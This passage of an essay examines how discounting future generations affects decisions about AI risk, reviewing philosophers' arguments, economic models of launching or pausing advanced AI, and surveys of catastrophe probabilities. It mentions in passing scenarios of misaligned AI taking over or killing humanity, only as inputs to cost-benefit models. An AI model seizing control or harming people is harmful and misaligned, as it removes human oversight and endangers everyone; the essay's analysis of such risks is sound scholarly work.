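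Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, are more sympathetic to Arrow. Money invested early has longer to grow, so it will often be cheaper for us to help later people than for them to help themselves. They think it unfair to burden present people for that reason alone, and suggest that we should have to pay only when the benefits exceed the costs by more than the same money would earn at the long-term interest rate.

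For AI risk, this concern about sacrifice is mostly a reason to limit total spending. The effort in the running example costs 1% of consumption for ten years, which is not an extreme sacrifice. A rule that no generation need give up more than 10% of its consumption would leave the effort's break-even probability unchanged from its value with δ at zero, but it would prevent the overshooting that worries Shulman and Thornley.

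Koopmans and another economist, Peter Diamond, also argued formally that a ranking of endless futures must favour earlier dates if it gives similar futures similar ranks and always counts a gain at any date as an improvement. Broome blames this result on the way Diamond measures similarity. Suppose one unit of welfare is spread equally over a million periods. An impartial ranking treats this as just as good as having the whole unit in the first period. But Diamond measures how far apart two futures are by the largest difference in any single period, so the future with the spread-out unit is only a millionth of a unit from one with no welfare at all, and the ranking must put it near the bottom. Broome seems right to reject this measure, because a million small benefits can add up to a large one.

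Arrow's own proposal, at the end of his introduction, is that each generation accepts that it ought to treat all generations equally but isn't willing to sacrifice itself completely to that principle, so it gives extra weight to itself and equal weight to all later generations. Each generation's preferences contain a one-time drop in weight, like the fixed fraction w. Arrow argues that when every generation behaves this way, they save as if they were discounting the future at a constant rate. A constant rate in people's behaviour could therefore come from two quite different views about how much later people matter.

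### Partiality towards nearer generations

Ramsey didn't always sound so strict. In a talk to friends at Cambridge, he compared his picture of the world to a drawing in perspective and added, "I apply my perspective not merely to space but also to time."

Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, gives a moral argument for giving later generations less weight. Someone can care more about nearer generations without thinking that later people are less important in themselves, just as a man can care more about his wife than about other people without thinking that she has a higher moral status. Most people accept special duties to their children, and somewhat weaker ones to their grandchildren. If these duties weaken with each generation, the extra weight given to a generation's welfare should shrink too.

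For an individual, this justifies discounting only their own descendants. A childless donor in Norway has no closer tie to a Bangladeshi child born next year than to one born in 2200. Mogensen's solution is to consider what people can have reason to do together. Suppose two mothers can save two of three drowning people if they cooperate. Each has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to them both. Neither mother has any special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, everyone now alive could share a reason to put the next generation first, because its members are their children. Mogensen thinks this shared point of view makes sense for some problems, including risks from AI.

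On this account δ can't stay constant, because family ties only add to the concern we owe any stranger. That addition can shrink to nothing, but it can't make a distant descendant count for less than a stranger alive today. At a constant 1.5% a year, one of us would count as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now, and to be consistent, one of us would also have to count as much as 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that, leaving extinction risk aside, the weight on a later person's welfare should never fall below 1/500.

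A falling discount rate can lead to inconsistent plans, as a moving horizon does. Mogensen replies that a society in 2126 will consist of different people with different families, so it can disagree with us without being irrational. This reply works well over a century but is less convincing over ten years, when most of the same citizens will still be around to see their government reverse its plans.

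Parfit and Broome accept that special ties may justify some discounting, but not for serious harms that we inflict. In Parfit's example, the US government should not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead of Americans. Mogensen replies that relationships matter even here, since it seems worse to divert a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger. Parfit's view is still plausible for governments, and on that view everyone killed by an AI catastrophe would count in full, including children born in the years before it. The view doesn't settle how much weight to give people who would never be born, because it is much less clear that anyone has harmed them.

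Mogensen also thinks that most of the partiality is optional. A parent may buy a child an expensive present instead of buying a cheaper one and giving the difference to very poor children abroad, but isn't obliged to. If the same is true between generations, a government that chose to discount very little would be doing nothing wrong.

### Nearness in time as a special tie

Lloyd goes further than Mogensen. He argues that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, whether or not the people are related, and that it can oblige us to save fewer people sooner rather than more people later.

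Lloyd's main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days. The other will destroy a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. She can stop only one of them, and many of the people he has asked think she should save the smaller town.

The example supports only a low discount rate. A rate of about 0.26% a year is enough to make 6,000 deaths in seventy years count the same as 5,000 now. Held constant, this rate would give an M of about 10 and a threshold of 0.08%, much closer to Stern's position than to Nordhaus's. The intuition may also have little to do with time itself. People may be allowing for the chance that in seventy years the missile won't work or somebody else will have disarmed it, even when the example rules this out.

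Lloyd considers whether people care less about the later town merely because they fail to imagine it vividly. He thinks this better explains why people neglect their own old age, which they may find unpleasant or hard to picture. Both towns in his example contain strangers, and he can stipulate that life will hardly change in seventy years, so neither town should be much easier to imagine.

To explain why nearness matters, Lloyd starts from the fact that nobody can have a duty to change what they can't affect. A person can affect only future events that a signal from them could reach without travelling faster than light. Two people who live at about the same time can affect nearly all the same events, so they must consider nearly the same things when working out their duties. Lloyd thinks this shared burden is a relationship that can create special obligations, as friendship does. It gives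 hardly any reason to favour people nearby in space, because light crosses the Earth in a small fraction of a second.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that such a weak connection can have this effect. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would all owe reparations, and people born later would not share that burden in the same way. It would be absurd if this merely possible guilt strengthened what living people owe each other, perhaps even enough to outweigh a real debt to the descendants of slaves. Beard and Kaczmarek find it more plausible that special duties come from actually working together.

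Like Mogensen, Lloyd thinks the weight on later welfare must level off above zero. In his view, there is a general duty to save anyone, however distant, and nearness only adds to it. Like other critics of constant discounting, he rejects it because it would eventually put one person today ahead of a billion people later.

### How far the weight can fall

The thresholds below are for the running example with a constant population. In each column, humanity lasts exactly the stated time if it avoids the AI catastrophe.

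| Weight on later welfare | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | One million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% a year forever | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| Falls by 1% a year until it reaches 1/500 | 0.26% | 0.22% | 0.012% |
| Drops once, to half, for everyone not yet born | 0.064% | 0.0066% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Never falls | 0.033% | 0.0033% | 1 in 3 million |

With a constant 1% discount rate, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million makes no difference to the break-even probability. With a minimum weight of 1/500, the horizon makes little difference up to 10,000 years, but over a million years the small weights add up and lower the break-even probability about twentyfold. Mogensen similarly argues that we may favour people near us in time, but that a large enough population in the far future could still require us to sacrifice a great deal.

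Lloyd thinks the minimum could well be lower than 1/500, which could affect where a donor should give. He uses the lowest published estimate of the cost of reducing extinction risk from biotechnology, $0.10 per year of life saved, or $7 for a 70-year life. At that price, a donor with $3,500 could add 500 lives in expectation, nearly all of them in the far future, or give it to the Against Malaria Foundation and save about one life soon. The malaria donation is better if a distant life counts for noticeably less than 1/500 of a present one. Lloyd finds that plausible, because the duty to save one person tomorrow might be stronger than the duty to save 500 people in a million years.

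Neither philosopher derives the number 1/500 from anything more basic, and intuitions about people a million years away are a weak basis for it. The cost estimate matters even more in Lloyd's example. At the top of the published range, $100 for each year of life, adding one life would cost $7,000, and the malaria donation would be better even without discounting.

### Equality and who can help whom

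Beard and Kaczmarek collect several reasons for giving later welfare less weight, but do not propose a particular rate. The reasons imply different patterns of decline in that weight over time.

One reason to give later welfare less weight is equality, since later people will probably be richer. A discount for this reason would rise and fall with economic growth, like the ηg term in the Ramsey formula. Another reason is special duties, which would fade over the generations, as in Mogensen's account.

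Another reason is that saving a life seems better than creating one, even when either would add 50 equally happy years, as in an example of Dasgupta's. This supports giving all people who don't yet exist the same reduced weight, since it gives no reason to count someone born in 2300 for less than someone born in 2100.

Beard and Kaczmarek's most original argument is about who can help whom. Suppose there are injured miners in two shafts, A and B, and a narrow tunnel lets people pass from A to B but not back. Only miners in A can help the injured there, but miners from either shaft can help the injured in B. If everyone gives all the injured equal attention, those in B will receive more help. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that the miners in A should favour their own shaft. We are like the miners in A, because nobody in the future can help us, while people in 2100 can get help from us and from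 each other.

This argument is reasonable for sharing the cost of schools or flood defences, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because if everyone dies in 2036, nobody will be alive in 2100 to help. Beard and Kaczmarek also believe that a duty is stronger when few others can carry it out, and only people alive before a catastrophe can prevent it.

At a constant rate, pure time preference greatly weakens the case for preventing extinction, although they think it does so only slightly. If the later risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, adding a δ of 1% raises the threshold in the running example from 0.032% to 0.28%, almost ninefold. Their comparison between preventing extinction and other ways of helping the far future is more convincing. Extinction removes the next century as well as the distant future, so much of the loss remains after discounting. By contrast, a policy that makes life 0.01%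 better in 100,000 years becomes worthless at almost any constant rate.

### Asking people how much later lives count

Surveys can show how people respond to particular choices, but not which of these arguments is right. In a 2003 study that Lloyd discusses, the decision researcher Shane Frederick asked about present and future lives in several ways. The last column shows what each answer would imply if δ were the only factor.

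| Question | Response | Implied δ |
|---|---|---|
| Is a death from pollution in 100 years as bad as one next year? | 64% said they were equally bad | Zero |
| How many lives saved in 100 years would be as good as 100 saved this year? | Median of 324 | About 1.2% a year |
| Save 100 people now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years? | 54% chose the first | Above 0.8% a year |
| Save 300 people in this generation, or 100 in each of three generations? | 80% chose to save 100 in each | No positive rate |

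The differences are large enough to affect policy. If the later extinction risk is 0.1% a year, the threshold in the running example is 0.032% using the answer to the first question and about 0.3% using the median answer to the second.

Caney cites the 64% and 80% figures as evidence that people don't favour discounting as strongly as many assume. Lloyd thinks neither figure counts against his view. Someone can believe that two deaths are equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one, much as a parent can feel a stronger duty to their own child while agreeing that another child's death would be just as bad. People who preferred to save 100 in each generation may have wanted to share the benefits fairly, even if they also gave nearer lives more weight. On balance, Lloyd reads the study as evidence that many people favour some time discounting, though he warns against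 drawing firm conclusions from it alone.

Frederick himself had doubts about the answers that favoured discounting. Asking people to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later may suggest to them that later lives ought to count for less. Respondents may also doubt that a programme would save anyone in a hundred years. The political scientist Michael Bechtel and his co-authors suggest that people may exaggerate their concern for the future to make a good impression, which would bias answers in the other direction.

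People's impatience in their own lives is a poor substitute for such questions. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews measured private impatience with three hypothetical choices and found that more impatient people discounted the future less when judging public policies. Bechtel's team found no relationship between private impatience and support for four policies aimed at the future. Others can respect a person's preference for having a pleasure sooner, even if it seems irrational. But as Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) points out, this doesn't support discounting between generations, because some people gain and others lose.

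Survey answers can help a government judge which policies its citizens would support. Official practice is also evidence of what voters will tolerate. Arrow notes that some standards for storing nuclear waste aim for a very small chance of a leak over ten thousand years, which makes sense only with almost no discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, harm at the end of that period would have practically no weight.

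But surveys, like willingness to pay, leave out the people with the most at stake, so an answer's popularity is weak evidence that it is right.

Agreement among experts is better evidence if they have considered the strongest opposing arguments. Philosophers mostly hadn't considered the arguments about partiality. When Mogensen wrote, the only sustained critical discussion by a moral philosopher that he knew of took up less than a page of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Economists have considered the consequences for saving much more carefully, but they still disagree.

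## How AI's benefits change the effect of counting future people

The calculations so far assume that making AI safer costs only money. Slowing AI down or refusing to build it would also delay or prevent benefits it might bring, such as faster economic growth or cures for fatal diseases. Someone deciding whether to build advanced AI therefore needs a different threshold, which is the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting for those benefits.

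Let A be the value of the future without advanced AI, and B its value if people build AI and it goes well. If a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, building AI is better when (1 − p) × B is greater than A, so the highest acceptable risk is

1 − A/B.

Counting future people lowers the break-even probability for spending on safety, but it can raise or lower the threshold A/B, because it increases both A and B. If AI would improve every later life in the same proportion as the lives of people now alive, A/B stays the same however many future people count. If AI would mainly help people now alive, counting later people lowers the threshold, because they would share the risk but get little of the benefit. If the gains keep growing from one generation to the next, counting later people raises the threshold.

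### A life of 40 years or 1,400

Bostrom starts from the fact that people are dying anyway, about 170,000 of them every day. Without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then raises the life expectancy of people now alive if

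(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's PDF calls it "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while Bostrom's forum version has "plausible".

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but they are easy to add. Suppose AI would do nothing for them, while a catastrophe would prevent them from living at all. With a present-generation multiplier of M, their lives amount to 40 × (M − 1) years for each person now alive, and the highest acceptable risk is

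(1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + 40 × (M − 1)) = 34 / (34 + M).

| M | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 25,000 (a million years) | 0.14% |

Raising M from 1 to 3 cuts the break-even probability for spending by two-thirds, but when AI's benefits are included, it lowers the threshold by only five percentage points. The effect is smaller because each living person stands to gain 1,360 years, while the extra generation adds only 80 years per living person to what is at stake.

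If AI would lengthen future lives 35-fold, as well as present ones, the threshold stays at 97% for every M. Even a 10% improvement in future lives would raise the threshold for a million-year future from 0.14% to about 9%. For someone who counts such a future in full, whether to build AI depends almost entirely on how good distant lives would be with and without it, which nobody knows.

Discounting also changes the result, because most of a 1,400-year life is far in the future. With Bostrom's constant mortality rates and a pure rate of time preference δ, a living person's remaining life is worth 1/(δ + 0.025) discounted years without AI and 1/(δ + 0.0007) with it. The difference between these is G. A constant population lives a total of 1/δ discounted years per head, so if AI doesn't improve future lives, the highest acceptable risk is G / (G + 1/δ).

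| Pure rate of time preference (δ) | Counting only the living, or AI improves all lives equally | Counting future people, whom AI doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 35% |
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 44% | 30% |

With Stern's δ of 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5%, the break-even probabilities for spending differed elevenfold, but those in the last column are 35% and 37%. A lower δ increases both what future people could lose and what living people could gain from centuries of extra life, and over this range the two effects nearly cancel.

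### Greater wealth

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk that would be worth. In his simplest model, a society decides how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Both the higher consumption and a catastrophe would affect every generation, so population size and the discount rate cancel out and M makes no difference.

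The answer depends instead on η, the parameter in the Ramsey formula that measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If η is 1, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If η is 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never turn it on at either value of η.

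When η is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth six years of average consumption. If η is 2, that limit is seven, so even infinite wealth could raise a person's welfare by only a sixth.

His second model compares never building AI with building an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once but carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. If η is 2 and the effective discount rate on the whole future is r, the highest acceptable risk is

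(1/7) × r / (r + 2%).

That is 7.1% when r is 2%, 3.1% when r is 0.55%, and close to zero when r is close to zero. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people near the ceiling, so AI only gets them there sooner. The more someone cares about later centuries, the less that head start is worth compared with what they would risk.

Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk with infinite wealth alone and with both benefits.

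| η | Wealth only, r = 2% | Wealth only, r = 0.55% | Wealth and lower mortality, r = 2% | Wealth and lower mortality, r = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

With lower mortality, caring more about the future makes a large risk acceptable instead of ruling it out. But the 91% comes mostly from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable at the lower discount rate. When he instead fixes the number of births and doubles the length of each life, adding up everyone's welfare without discounting justifies a risk of up to 50%.

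The paper appeared in a journal as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension for non-economists, describes a version of the model in which people discount their own later years at an individual rate and a government discounts later generations at a social rate. Suppose AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and people discount their own lives at 1% a year. A life is then worth about 67 discounted years instead of 50. If extra wealth adds almost nothing, the highest acceptable risk is 25%. Setting the individual rate to zero raises this to Jones's 50%. The social rate doesn't affect the result because every generation gains in the same proportion.

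People may also disagree about η for reasons that have little to do with future generations. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He also expects people in poor countries to accept more risk than people in rich ones, because extra income would help them more.

### Why patience can raise or lower the acceptable risk

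Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, vary the discount rate and η together. They define an AI takeover as AI making society's main decisions. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and by 5% to 40% a year after a takeover by AI that serves human interests. They calculate the largest risk of immediate extinction that a planner acting for everyone should accept in exchange for the faster growth.

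With AI growth of 30% and η at 1, the acceptable risk is 34% when δ is 5% and 88% when δ is 0.2%, so patience makes the planner more willing to gamble. When η is 1, welfare rises by an equal amount each time consumption doubles, and it can go on rising forever. If L is today's yearly welfare, the ratio of the two futures is

A/B = (L + 1.75%/δ) / (L + 30%/δ).

As δ falls, growth matters more and today's welfare matters less. The ratio approaches 1.75/30, or about 6%, and the acceptable risk approaches 94%.

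With η at 1.5, the planner never accepts a risk above 0.28%, and patience now lowers the acceptable risk over most of the range of δ. It falls from 0.28% when δ is 3% to 0.08% when δ is 0.2%. Welfare now has a ceiling, so most of AI's advantage comes early, before ordinary growth catches up. A patient planner gives more weight to later centuries, when people would be nearly as well off without AI but would not exist after a catastrophe. The acceptable risk hardly changes when δ is between 3% and 5%, because a very impatient planner also discounts some of the early gains. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept more risk, which is true of their results for η = 1 but not of most of their results for η = 1.5.

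(At one point they also give the acceptable risk for a δ of 3% and an η of 1.5 as 0.0028%. Their table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and they use the correct percentage later in the paper.)

The very low figures for η = 1.5 depend on an assumption that is hard to defend. Welfare in the model is zero at a minimum level of consumption, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which seems to put the minimum at about a dollar a year. With η at 1.5, people would then already have more than 99.5% of the greatest possible welfare, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses a value of six. The next table repeats the calculation with Jones's value and changes nothing else.

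| δ | η = 1, published | η = 1, recalculated | η = 1.5, published | η = 1.5, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 91% | 0.08% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 69% | 78% | 0.22% | 12% |
| 3% | 45% | 59% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 5% | 34% | 47% | 0.28% | 16% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a moderately cautious planner would avoid AI in nearly all cases unless it was almost completely safe. With a more ordinary value of life, the reversal still holds, but the same planner would accept a risk of 4% to 16%.

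All this assumes that any extinction would be immediate. If extinction were certain but came later, a more patient planner would be less willing to build AI, even with η at 1, because the benefits would come before the loss. Growiec and Prettner find that, with AI growth of 30%, a planner with a δ of 5% would build AI if humanity could expect at least 30 more years, while a planner with a δ of 0.2% would require at least 267.

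Safety is still worth paying for when the acceptable risk is high. With η at 1 and δ at 3%, the planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to go without AI. But if the planner could pay to make AI safe, they would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk. The larger the benefits of AI, the more people lose if it kills them before they can enjoy those benefits.

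### Waiting for safer AI

Most supporters of a pause want to launch AI later at a lower risk, but a choice between launching now and never launching leaves that option out. Houlden adds the option to Jones's model, along with ordinary growth of 2% a year when AI is switched off. Even without the option to delay, ordinary growth makes AI less attractive. In the case that changed most, the best length of time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15.

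He then considers a six-month pause that lowers AI's yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring growth of 30% a year. The pause is worthwhile only if welfare keeps rising fairly fast with wealth and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4%, because the delay does more harm than the extra safety does good.

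When Houlden let the length of the pause vary, no pause was the best choice in many of his original results. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had settled on local optima and missed better ones. He left the old table in place, but with his new code pauses are worthwhile in more settings, so his original conclusion that they are worthwhile only under fairly special conditions now looks too strong. In the original results, a lower discount rate made the best pause much longer, at least when welfare rose fast enough with wealth for a pause to be worthwhile.

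Bostrom also models waiting to launch AI. In his basic version, the risk at launch falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety work continues, but 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting makes sense until the yearly drop in risk no longer makes up for those deaths. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is 32%.

That death rate is much too high for the near future. It gives people the right average remaining life, 40 years, but the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rates differ because most people who die are old, whereas Bostrom's model makes everyone equally likely to die in any given year. In a population with ages spread evenly from 0 to 80, the best time to launch is after about 16 years, when the risk is about 22%, even if only people already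 alive count.

Counting future people lengthens the wait further. The next table uses the death rate Bostrom uses. It assumes that AI doesn't improve future lives and that a catastrophe causes the same loss to future people whenever it happens.

| M | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 years | 32% |
| 3 | 10 years | 30% |
| 25 | 20 years | 18% |
| 25,000 | about 250 years | about 1 in 800,000 |

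Counting one more generation adds only about a year, less than correcting the death rate does. Counting a million years in full means waiting until everyone now alive is dead. If AI would lengthen future lives 35-fold too, the best wait in the last row would be shorter, about 200 years, because each year of delay would still deprive people of longer lives after everyone now alive had died. Someone who expects AI to improve a million years of lives this much should therefore accept a risk of up to 97% if the choice is now or never, but should wait about two centuries if waiting keeps making AI safer at this rate. This is the astronomical waste argument, and it works only if people can wait without losing the chance to launch and without another disaster striking first.

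Discounting usually lengthens the wait in Bostrom's models, because extra centuries of life lose much of their value. But if AI would also improve the quality of life enough, the effect reverses, and impatient people want to launch sooner.

His more detailed models favour moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A pause is most valuable then because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. That expectation is plausible, but he assumes the rates of progress rather than measuring them.

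### Whether a little concern for posterity changes the answer

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that would die. A critic on an online forum used this to compare two deals. In the first, everyone has a 97% chance of dying together and a 3% chance of all living for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Someone who counts only the living and adds up their expected years would value the deals equally. Anyone who cares even slightly about posterity should prefer the second, because the survivors can have descendants. But most people would find the second deal horrifying, so the critic concludes that they should reject the first too.

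Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk above which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that he never meant to call it acceptable. His simplest model leaves out how benefits and losses are distributed, among other things, and he does not think any of his models can settle policy alone. He also suggested that killing a random part of humanity may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the second deal produces extremely unequal outcomes. The critic answered that the more elaborate models can still favour launching at a high risk, as in the example with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

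Concern for future generations matters less to this argument than it seems to. It settles the choice between two otherwise equal deals, but giving one more generation full weight lowers the threshold only from 97% to 92%. The argument is persuasive mostly because the second deal is horrifying. If people are horrified that some would gain from the deaths of others, their reaction doesn't apply to the first deal, in which everyone shares the same fate. It applies only if they are horrified by the number of deaths.

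Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his concern for future generations. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others now alive. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel, because an old person may want to delay AI for a grandchild and a young person may want to hurry it for a grandparent. Concern for people not yet born wouldn't cancel in this way, because they can't die while waiting for AI.

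Haggstrom also expects that most people would be appalled to be asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, though Bostrom himself thinks few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom allows for such caution by making each extra year of life worth somewhat less than the one before, using a value from health economics. In the simple comparison between 40 and 1,400 years, that lowers the acceptable risk only to about 93%. It would fall to 50% only if 1,400 years of life were just twice as good as 40.

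Even if the calculations favoured launching, Haggstrom would first want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Such a vote would protect living people from a gamble they hadn't agreed to, but people not yet born couldn't take part.

Some supporters of faster AI development defend counting mainly the living. They point out that nobody would accept a terrible war for its supposed benefits over the next billion years, since we can't predict effects so far ahead. Delaying AI would do known harm to people alive today, and it might not change the distant future at all if AI takes over eventually anyway. This is a fair challenge to the claim that a short delay would permanently improve the future. It is less convincing about extinction, whose effect on later generations is much easier to predict.

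They reply that an AI catastrophe differs from an asteroid strike because AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and might build a civilization of their own, so intelligent life would not end with humanity. Whether this makes up for any of the loss depends on whether such systems would be conscious and have lives worth living. It also depends on whether someone values future people as human descendants, as a parent who wants grandchildren does, or would value any good life equally.

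The same supporters would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. Suppose AI would give everyone 1,400 years of life, and 0.75% of people now alive die in each year of delay. If only the living count, delay is worthwhile when each year of it lowers the risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points, which supports both judgments. If M is 3, the required reduction is still about 0.71 points a year. A decade's delay to cut the risk by one point becomes worthwhile only when M exceeds about 230. If AI does nothing for future people, that means counting roughly the next 9,000 years in full.

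## When the choice of weight changes the spending decision

The effort in the running example breaks even at a risk of 0.83% for someone who counts only the living, and at 0.033% for someone who counts the next thousand years in full (M = 25). Choosing between these two views changes the spending decision only if the risk is between those figures. Both people would consider the effort worthwhile at a risk of 5%, and neither would at 0.01%, though someone who counts a million years still would.

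### Estimates of the risk

The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers how likely future advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The survey used four versions of the question, and the median was 10% for one and 5% for the other three, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

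A risk of 5% can't be compared directly with the living-only threshold of 0.83%, because this version of the question has no end date. Spread evenly over a century, 5% is about 0.5% a decade, which is below the threshold. The question also covers futures in which people lose control of events but stay alive, which might be much less bad for them than dying.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures rise to 1%, 5%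 and 10%. The institute's summary gives no sample size.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They gave separate forecasts for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. In another project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

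The table converts these answers to an average risk per decade, assuming that the yearly risk is constant until the date in the question, or for a century if the question gave no date. The last column shows the smallest M that would justify the effort in the running example. The last row comes from leaders in AI safety and related fields, who answered before a meeting in February 2026.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Risk per decade | M needed |
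|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | 0.5% | 1.6 |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2050 | 1% | 0.4% | 2 |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2050 | 5% | 2.1% | 1 |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 2 |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | About 80 |
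| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 2.9% | 1 |
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.016% | About 50 |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 3.8% | 1 |

Half of these rows need an M of at least about 2. The 2026 experts' estimates may belong with them even if progress is rapid, because a disaster that kills 10% of humanity is much less severe than extinction. In 2022, AI experts thought extinction by 2050 was about 22% as likely as a disaster that kills 10% of humanity. If that ratio still holds, the 2026 estimates imply an extinction risk per decade of about 0.46% with rapid progress and 0.09% with slow progress. Both are in the range where the weight on future people determines the spending decision.

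But disasters short of extinction also matter to people now alive. Suppose these disasters kill a fifth of humanity on average, and the effort prevents them as well as it prevents extinction. The rapid-progress risk of 2.1% is then as bad for people now alive as a 0.78% chance that everyone dies, which is almost exactly at the threshold.

Other estimates are much higher. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies develop AI at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its lower case is 25%, the probability that forecasters at Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. At either probability, the effort in the running example is easily worth its cost to someone who counts only people alive today, at least if most of those catastrophes would kill people.

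In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support such numbers. Shendruk is responding to a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk also describes this as a chance of destruction by 2030, which would make the yearly risk more than twice as high. Shendruk is right that these numbers are judgements, and the answers of the concerned and sceptical groups differ by a factor of more than 150. But a government can't avoid the problem by ignoring the numbers. If it cares about the living and rejects the effort in the running example, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.83% or the effort wouldn't work, and it has no data for that either.

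Two other surveys add less evidence than they seem to. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models were trained on human writing, very likely including discussions of the same surveys, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI and reports that most were not preoccupied with existential threats. This shows what researchers worry about, not how likely they think extinction is, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

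### Above the threshold, the weight changes the budget

When the risk is above 0.83%, everyone in the running example would pay for the first effort, but they may disagree about a second. Suppose the second effort costs the same but removes only 2% of the original risk, because the first one used the best ideas. Its break-even probability is 4.2% for someone who counts only the living and 1.4% for someone with an M of 3. At a risk of 2.1%, both would pay for the first effort, but only the person with an M of 3 would also pay for the second.

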